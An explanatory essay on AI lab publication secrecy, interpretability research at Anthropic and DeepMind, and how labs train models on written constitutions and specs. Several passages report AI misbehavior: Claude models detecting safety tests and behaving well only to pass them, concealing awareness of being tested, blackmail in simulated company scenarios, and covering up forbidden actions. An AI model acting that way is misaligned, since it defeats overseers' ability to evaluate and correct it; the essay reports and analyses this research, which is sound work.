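What a lab publishes affects how much rivals can learn from it without hiring its researchers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, long known for publishing its research openly, had begun to hold some papers back. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI.

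Nolan reports that DeepMind could delay a strategically sensitive paper on generative AI for six months. Researchers also needed several approvals to publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. The reported reasons were that a paper might give away a valuable technique or cause embarrassment. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models did worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

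DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research. It did not deny the embargo in that reply, and Demis Hassabis later more or less conceded the commercial motive. Albergotti (2026) quotes him in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* as saying that commercial pressure had made the company less open, which he called "a shame" but "understandable."

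Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would probably not release a project like AlphaFold as readily under the new rules. AlphaFold is a doubtful example, since the reported embargo was for generative AI, not protein structure prediction. The rules matter more for research on language models, where most alignment work takes place.

### Review at OpenAI

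A former OpenAI employee, who stayed anonymous because he feared retaliation, gave Transformer a similar account of that company. He remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. Researchers sometimes didn't start projects they expected to cause trouble, so a count of blocked papers would miss part of the effect.

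Another researcher left after accusing OpenAI of silencing research. The company denied it and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had also mentioned difficulty publishing when he left in October 2024. People who quit may remember the review process more harshly than those who stayed, but accounts from two rival companies still describe the same concern with appearances.

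### Measures of the wider trend

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models, such as whether they describe their training data. This yearly index is the most systematic measure of developers' openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, while OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

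The average exaggerates the decline. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators in 2025 and made several stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored low. The other nine companies average about 49, so the four additions account for roughly half of the drop.

The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic was one of those that stopped. Much of the 2024 improvement in scores had come from new information in such reports, so the scores partly measure how willing companies are to answer academics' questions.

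Google and OpenAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

There is less evidence for 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a decline in 2025 after a better 2024, the same pattern as in the transparency index, and probably relies on the same evidence. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* states more specifically that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

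Paper counts are harder to interpret. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted generative-AI papers from five companies and six American universities. With credit for each paper split among its authors' institutions, OpenAI had only 64 papers and Anthropic 62 from January 2020 to March 2025. These totals end just before the Financial Times story on DeepMind's new rules, so they can't show the rules' effect. Google's fall in the NeurIPS ranking is consistent with it publishing less, but growth at Chinese universities could also explain the fall.

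### OpenAI's pretraining record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released a record of how well its models predict text before any later training, which it could easily have kept secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but decided that the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

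The measure is called log-perplexity. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the model gave probability p₁ to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens. Then

Log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens.

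OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, in an analysis from the AI evaluator METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

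In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) called the release "great and rare transparency." In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures but warned that differences in data and in how models divide text into tokens make labs hard to compare. OpenAI also admits that its sample was small.

The figures help outsiders judge how fast AI is improving. They also gave rivals useful evidence that pretraining could still produce large gains, but they don't explain how OpenAI achieved those gains.

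### What a paper leaves out

When a lab withholds a paper on a technique, its experienced researchers become more valuable to competitors. A rival then has to hire someone who knows the technique or discover it independently. If the paper were published, the rival could read it and would need to hire only for the tacit knowledge that makes the technique work.

Even a published paper may leave out the failed runs, the exact mixture of training data and many of the settings. Suppose a paper reports that a model improved after its developer changed the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and dialogue in its training data. The paper doesn't give the proportions or the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. If a rival tries every mixture in steps of 10 percentage points, with at least 10% of each ingredient, it has 84 mixtures to test. Testing each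 with three plausible learning rates takes 252 trial runs. Each run takes three days, and the rival can do ten at a time.

| What the rival knows | Trial runs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only what is in the paper | 252 | 78 days |
| Also that two of the learning rates fail | 84 | 27 days |
| Also that code should be at least 40% of the data | 20 | 6 days |

A new employee who remembers two facts could save the rival 72 days, mostly by knowing what failed, if trade-secret law doesn't stop the employee from using those facts.

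These numbers are invented. A real lab would search more cleverly, and it wouldn't need to find the same recipe, only one that works as well. But small trial runs can miss problems that appear only in a full-sized model. If a full training run takes three months, a warning about one such problem could save that time and the cost of the run. And if the first lab had published nothing, the rival might not have known to investigate the data mixture.

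If a DeepMind researcher in London has a six-month non-compete and leaves after a paper's embargo begins, they can't start at a rival until the embargo has ended.

### How fast secrets leak

Albergotti asked people at leading labs whether secrecy slows AI progress. They generally said it doesn't, because people change companies so quickly that "the research might as well be published." Hassabis disagrees and thinks the retreat from open research is one of the things holding AI back. Neither he nor the lab employees quantified the effect, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long an unpublished training method stays inside one lab.

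DeepMind's managers evidently think they can keep some methods secret for months. If important methods reached rivals within weeks, a six-month embargo would annoy researchers and protect very little. The managers could be wrong, and a rule can stay in place for a long time without anyone checking whether it works.

It is easier to measure how quickly rivals catch up in overall capability. The research group Epoch AI keeps a dated list of the models that have led its capability index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days in spring 2025 before OpenAI's o3 overtook it. OpenAI then led for seven months, until Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November. OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2 Pro.

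These gaps are poor evidence of leaks. Twenty-three days is very little time to learn a rival's method, train a large model with it and release the result, so OpenAI almost certainly had GPT-5.2 Pro well under way before Gemini 3 Pro came out. The margins were also so small that the uncertainty ranges of successive leaders overlap. Two labs can stay close because secrets pass between them, or because they have similar staff, money and computers and work on the same problems, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

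### Alignment methods are more public

Labs still publish a lot of safety research. Strauss and colleagues found that 383 of the companies' 2,157 generative-AI papers (18%) were about safety and reliability, compared with 795 of the universities' 6,104 (13%). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The companies were also concentrating more on alignment and on testing models before release.

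So researchers changing labs are probably the main way training know-how spreads, but not the main way alignment methods do. Preference training reached Meta without any of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued their own versions of Anthropic's scaling policy within months of its publication. A company has less reason to hide a safety method than a way to train a better model for less money, and publishing the safety method earns it some credit with regulators and recruits.

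But the two kinds of knowledge overlap, because preference training also makes models more useful. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's record that, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5, nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models. During those years, a discovery that improved preference training would also have been commercially sensitive. A lab might publish the general method but withhold details, such as how it chose its raters or stopped a model from exploiting errors in the reward model. A rival would then have to hire people who knew those details, as it would for pretraining.

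Labs also share their methods more fully than the information needed to check them. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose the results of their risk tests but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. A rival can therefore copy an alignment method from a paper but be unable to confirm how well it worked for the original lab. Unless the rival runs its own tests, both labs rely on the same assumption that the method works, which creates a risk of common-mode failure.

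### Results that labs may hold back

Published safety research may also be unrepresentative. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than discussion of its downsides. If the same standard applies to alignment results, published work will overrepresent successes.

Suppose several labs run 20 tests of a safety method, and it works in 10. They publish 9 of the successes and 3 of the failures. A reader sees 9 successes in 12 tests, a rate of 75%, when the true rate is 50%. Every lab that relies on the published record will overestimate how well the method works.

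There is no direct evidence of how large this bias is. The reported cases at DeepMind involved unfavorable comparisons and a competitor's weaknesses, and none of the accounts identifies an alignment failure that a lab concealed. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives discourage companies from studying harm caused by their products. They found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. But the figure for universities was 6%, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Universities may neglect these subjects because they can't get data on how people use the products.

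Labs do publish some results that make them look bad. An Anthropic founder co-wrote the paper on sycophancy in AI assistants, including Anthropic's own, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. But outsiders can't count the results that reviewers blocked. Navaie's proposed code would at least let readers see how much was missing.

Researchers who change jobs may partly correct the bias by warning their new employer about a method they no longer trust. Hiring from a rival would then make the two labs less likely to repeat the same mistake.

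## Interpretability research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published evidence against sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that it had spent much of the previous year developing and that Anthropic also used. Neel Nanda, who led the team, had worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, so outsiders can trace this research agenda through researchers' careers as well as their papers.

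### Olah and Nanda

Olah left university at 18, did independent research on a fellowship and then joined Google Brain, according to *Chris Olah*, a profile on a personal notes site. He later joined OpenAI's Clarity team. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls Olah one of the first to attempt a systematic program of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into its parts and explain how they interact. Until 2020 this work was mostly on image models. Researchers found some neurons that detected wheels and others that detected cars, and learned that a car neuron relied partly on wheel neurons firing below it.

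When Olah and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, they made interpretability central to the company's direction and turned to language models. In June, Fortune (2026) still described Olah as the company's interpretability research lead.

Nanda graduated from Cambridge, did several research internships and joined Anthropic to work with Olah on language models. He had left to do independent research by February 2023, when the podcast AXRP (2023) released an interview with him. He later moved to DeepMind, where he runs the mechanistic interpretability team. On his website, Nanda describes the job as trying to "reverse engineer the algorithms and structures" that a network has learned. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he has also trained about 50 alumni of its fellowship. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a careers podcast, reports that seven of the 50 junior researchers Nanda had mentored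 now work at major AI companies.

Both Olah and Nanda started by assuming that a network can be broken down into parts people can understand. This is a stronger claim than the fifth candidate assumption, that studying a model's internals will help make it safe. A rough or partial understanding could help with safety even if nobody ever finds a complete set of parts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

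As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Most of these numbers, or neurons, do not stand for a single concept. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons and reuses each neuron in many combinations.

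A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation x into a longer list of features, f, most of which are zero. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the size of its feature and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both halves to minimize

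‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature sizes multiplied by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty for using features.

Suppose a model has only two neurons but represents three concepts. Medicine has the direction (1, 0), threats have (0, 1) and poison has (0.6, 0.8). The model produces the activation (3, 4), and λ is 0.1.

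| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 3, threats 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Poison 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Poison 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.4975 |

The autoencoder uses a single "poison" feature because activating one feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating two. The penalty also makes the feature's activation slightly too small, since shrinking it lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. DeepMind's version avoids this shrinkage by penalizing the number of active features instead of their size.

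The formula does not test whether the model was using a concept of poison or combining medicine with threats. A real autoencoder also has to learn the directions, which come without labels. A person or another AI model names each feature afterward from the text that activates it.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Some features affect what a model does. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

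DeepMind's team began working on sparse autoencoders after Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity" in October 2023, by which time Nanda had left Anthropic. In an early progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale the method up and study its basic science, and it credited Anthropic's monthly updates with inspiring the format. So Nanda probably brought the goal of reverse-engineering networks with him, but sparse autoencoders, the main tool, reached DeepMind through published work. Amodei says others discovered this use of sparse autoencoders in parallel with Anthropic, so DeepMind might have adopted them even without the Anthropic paper.

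### DeepMind's test

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's features against the right answers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something that simpler methods do badly.

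Smith and colleagues trained probes to recognize when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user disguises the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. The rival probes could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected these to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up coincidences in its training data.

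The study used Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. It checked the results on another 1,014 prompts of the same kind and 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as those that asked the model only to count the words in a harmful request.

The linear probe's chance of rating a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

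Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation instead of the original. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction error therefore contained some information about harmful intent.

The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues clean up the data. Its features showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have identified those examples just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other giveaways, which probably also helped the linear probe generalize. But they think they could have found the problem with simpler methods, given more time.

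Other tests of sparse autoencoders were also disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels, Nanda and colleagues tested the method on 113 classification tasks and found no way of adding it to simple methods that consistently improved results. Other groups had poor results when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge. Anthropic, however, had found that they gave a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. After weighing these results, DeepMind's team decided to make basic research on the method a lower priority. It kept sparse autoencoders as a tool but suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

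### Did the test measure the right thing?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on the Alignment Forum that even an autoencoder that split a model perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a better classifier. He thought the experiment showed a limit of interpretability in general more than a flaw in this one tool. If he is right, the result was worse for both labs than DeepMind had suggested.

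Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair because the linear probe learned from labels that matched a human concept of harmful intent, while the autoencoder might have found the model's own, slightly different concept. A fairer test would be whether the features could predict the model's behavior, such as refusing a request.

Nanda replied that safety teams need to detect harmful intent, so a tool that detects it badly has a practical weakness whatever the reason. That is a good argument for using probes to detect harmful intent, but it doesn't settle whether networks have understandable parts. The concept of harmful intent might be a messy mixture even in a network that has such parts.

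Marks agreed that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model "probably do have a big update to make." He said he had never needed one. He had treated sparse autoencoders as a fancy way to group similar activations, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful.

### From full explanation to practical work

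On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the lab's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, both its own and other people's. It also regretted that in 2024 it had judged its autoencoders by how well they traded off reconstruction error against sparsity, the two terms in the loss. Nobody could say how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, although a lower error sounded like progress.

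The team now starts with a safety problem, chooses a task that measures progress on it and tries the simplest method first. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks before they look for a task that tests what they have learned. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and said that safety would need a portfolio of methods.

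The announcement's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of bad behavior had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at detecting tests and was behaving well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

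In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's negative results, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and wanted it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He expected the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

Anthropic also kept using the kind of features that DeepMind had come to doubt. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two possible answers each. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level. Suppressing one feature related to refusal raised it to 93%. This is the kind of precise explanation that the original agenda was meant to produce, although it covers a narrow behavior in a small model.

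By May 2026 Anthropic had a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in place of a list of features. Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

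Lindsey announced the broader change in priorities on December 3, 2026. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. Over the previous year it had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new work on how models think at different levels of detail. Explaining networks completely had proved difficult, while turning activations into text was working better. The team had also put a lot of work into investigating misbehavior by AI models, such as attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

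### Did DeepMind's evidence influence Anthropic?

DeepMind published its negative results before Anthropic changed its priorities, but that order doesn't show that one caused the other. Anthropic's researchers already knew about many of the method's flaws. Lindsey and two Anthropic colleagues, along with Nanda and others, had written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a January review that DeepMind's team later cited for a list of those flaws. Lindsey's team had also done its practical work on Sonnet 4.5 before DeepMind announced its new approach.

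Marks's reply shows that at least one Anthropic researcher read the March results closely and accepted part of the argument. But the reply is weak evidence that the results changed his mind, because he said he had always had modest hopes for the method.

Subhash Kantamneni was first author on the paper on 113 tasks, written with Nanda and another member of DeepMind's team. By May 2026, Kantamneni was at Anthropic and was a lead author on the work on natural language autoencoders. Kantamneni had tested sparse autoencoders and found them lacking, and was now helping Anthropic build an alternative. Kantamneni may have persuaded colleagues there to rely less on the older method, or Anthropic may have hired someone who shared doubts it already had. Neither Anthropic nor Kantamneni seems to have said publicly which happened.

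The evidence is better that Anthropic's work influenced DeepMind's. Nanda gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after DeepMind's announcement, and listed Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 among the case studies that had been "pretty influential" in his thinking. That work can't fully explain his change of view, though, since MATS dates the start of his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024, before Sonnet 4.5 was released.

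Both teams also mention that more capable models began to do things safety researchers had previously only worried about, which made it possible to study those problems directly. This outside cause could have changed each lab's plans separately.

Whether or not DeepMind's decision to publish changed Anthropic's plans, it let researchers elsewhere see how the test worked, challenge it and avoid repeating it. The team posted the results informally because it didn't think they would make a good paper, and a LessWrong moderator featured the post partly because it reported a failure.

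### Hendrycks's criticism

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field should have been more skeptical from the start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, which scientists rarely understand by tracing every part. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes. If everything it does could be explained briefly enough for a person to grasp, developers could presumably replace it with something far smaller. A short explanation that leaves out rare cases is less useful for safety, because those are often the dangerous ones.

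Hendrycks and Hiscott also review interpretability's record. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determine a model's answer, but a 2020 study found the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on such work "roughly nonexistent" and say support for it should depend on results, not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers."

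Some evidence supports the charge about influence. Amodei has urged rivals to invest in interpretability and said that Anthropic is funding start-ups in the field. Transformer quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on why interpretability is popular: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on this branch of interpretability, which is a large number compared with a 2025 estimate of about 600 people in all technical safety research.

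But nobody has measured how much of this interest came from Anthropic or its allies. Much interpretability research needs little computing power, which makes it attractive to students regardless of what a company's leaders think. Google funds DeepMind, so DeepMind did not need to please outside grantmakers when it adopted sparse autoencoders or when it cut back on them. Hendrycks also has a stake in the argument because he has worked on representation engineering, the alternative that the article recommends.

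The claim that interpretability has produced almost nothing is harder to defend now than it was in May 2025. Lindsey reports that tools that turn activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. Researchers also used interpretability to fix the tests of Sonnet 4.5. But that success supports part of Hendrycks's argument, because finding a direction across many neurons and adjusting it is much closer to representation engineering than to compiling a complete list of a model's parts.

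Anthropic and DeepMind have therefore both moved away from the assumption that Olah and Nanda started with, but still rely on the weaker assumption that studying a model's internals will help make it safe. Their current approaches are also fairly similar. Both labs reduced their work on understanding models thoroughly at about the same time, which will be a problem if that is the only way to make future models safe.

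Some researchers outside the two labs still think a thorough understanding of neural networks is possible. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he returned to the image model that had helped convince researchers, including him, that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had made sense. He found that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of them were easy to interpret.

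Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and language models may differ. If he is right, sparse autoencoders were a complicated solution to a problem that researchers had misdiagnosed, and both labs made the same mistake. He still assumes that a network has understandable parts, but he looks for them in the neurons themselves.

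## How far Anthropic's alignment methods differ from OpenAI's

Anthropic's founders kept using preference training after they left OpenAI, so the split didn't by itself produce a new way of aligning a model. Each company later wrote a document describing how its models should behave. The two documents now read very differently, and the companies' models often answer hard questions differently, but the methods the companies use to train models on these documents have become more alike.

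| Date | Company | What it published or released |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Anthropic | Constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | The first Model Spec |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Deliberative alignment, used in its o1 model |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, the first model with its revised safety training |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Claude's present constitution |

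Either company may have used a method internally before these dates.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's early assistants tended to dodge controversial questions, because the people who rated their answers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to get a model that would refuse such requests and explain why. They also wanted to do it without human judgments of harm. They started with a model that preference training had made helpful but not harmless, and then went through five steps:

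1. The model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. For example, it recommends an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi.
2. The model criticizes its answer in light of a written principle and rewrites it. It can do this several times, with a principle picked at random each time.
3. Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the final rewrites.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI model chooses the one that fits a principle better.
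5. Anthropic combines these choices with human judgments of helpfulness, trains a reward model on both, and uses it for reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harm, which number in the tens of thousands in ordinary preference training, with about ten principles. They chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, for research purposes. Crowdworkers who compared the results found the new model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. However, the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favored a method designed to avoid evasion.

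The last step of constitutional AI is the 2017 preference method, with an AI instead of humans judging which responses are less harmful. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had co-written the 2017 paper at OpenAI, also co-wrote "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes constitutional AI as improving on RLHF and partly replacing it. Anthropic changed the judge but kept the assumption that a model trained to satisfy a judge will turn out well.

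### The Model Spec and deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior." Each principle and rule in the Spec has a set level of authority. OpenAI's rules outrank instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions outrank users'. The principles include that a model should have no agenda of its own and should assume that users have good intentions. A model isn't supposed to try to benefit humanity unless someone instructs it to. OpenAI has put a revised version of the Spec in the public domain, so any rival may copy it.

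A rulebook has no effect until training connects it to a model. Before o1, OpenAI's models had to work out the rules from large numbers of labeled examples, without seeing the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the text directly:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives the model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
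3. A reward model that can also see the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the rest.
4. It fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy unprompted and reason about it.
5. It uses reinforcement learning, with the same policy-reading reward model, to make the reasoning more effective.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends o1 a coded message asking how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message, recalls that it must not help people break the law, notices that the code is probably a trick, and refuses. The training method does not require people to label any answers. OpenAI mentioned it in the o1 system card, its safety report on the model, dated December 5, 2024, two weeks before explaining it.

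OpenAI presented deliberative alignment as a break with constitutional AI, and the two methods did differ at the time. Anthropic's 2022 method used principles to produce training labels but did not teach the model the principles themselves, whereas o1 learned the text of OpenAI's safety specifications and could recall it.

The method works well but not perfectly. In OpenAI's own tests of how often its models follow the whole Model Spec, the rate rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

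### How Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution

Anthropic's present constitution has about 20,000 words (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*), and the company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Claude's Constitution*, whose lead authors were Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, also credits "several Claude models." It describes a character more than a set of rules. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) summed up the aim as teaching the chatbot how to think as well as what to do.

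Claude's constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, and Anthropic explains the reasons for each. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight for now, because nobody can yet check a model's values well enough to trust its judgment. Claude does not owe this cooperation to anyone who has taken control of it illegitimately.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how Anthropic trains these ideas into a model. They began with the simulated companies in which Claude 4 and other models had resorted to blackmail. They considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main problem was that nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat without tools. When Claude acted as an agent with access to email, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, which includes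 a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

In a smaller set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which Claude itself was tempted to misbehave. It was crucial to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

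Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a separate experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5.

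Results from Anthropic's own models show that good scores on the blackmail test don't prove the broader problem is solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an outside assessment, found Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 considerably worse in everyday use than Anthropic's descriptions had suggested.

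### The two methods compared

In 2024, OpenAI's deliberative alignment differed from Anthropic's constitutional AI mainly because it taught the model the text of the policy. Anthropic now teaches the text of its constitution too, but through documents instead of reasoning examples. Both companies produce good examples by adding guidance to the model's instructions and collecting the improved answers. They then remove the guidance before training, so that the model learns to behave as if the guidance were still there.

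Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods both begin with a document that people wrote, use AI models to turn it into training data, and finish with reinforcement learning. Nothing in the public record shows that a researcher who changed employers brought the technique from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI had described it publicly, and Anthropic's researchers cite OpenAI's deliberative alignment in their work. Kutasov and colleagues hope other labs will adopt their techniques in turn.

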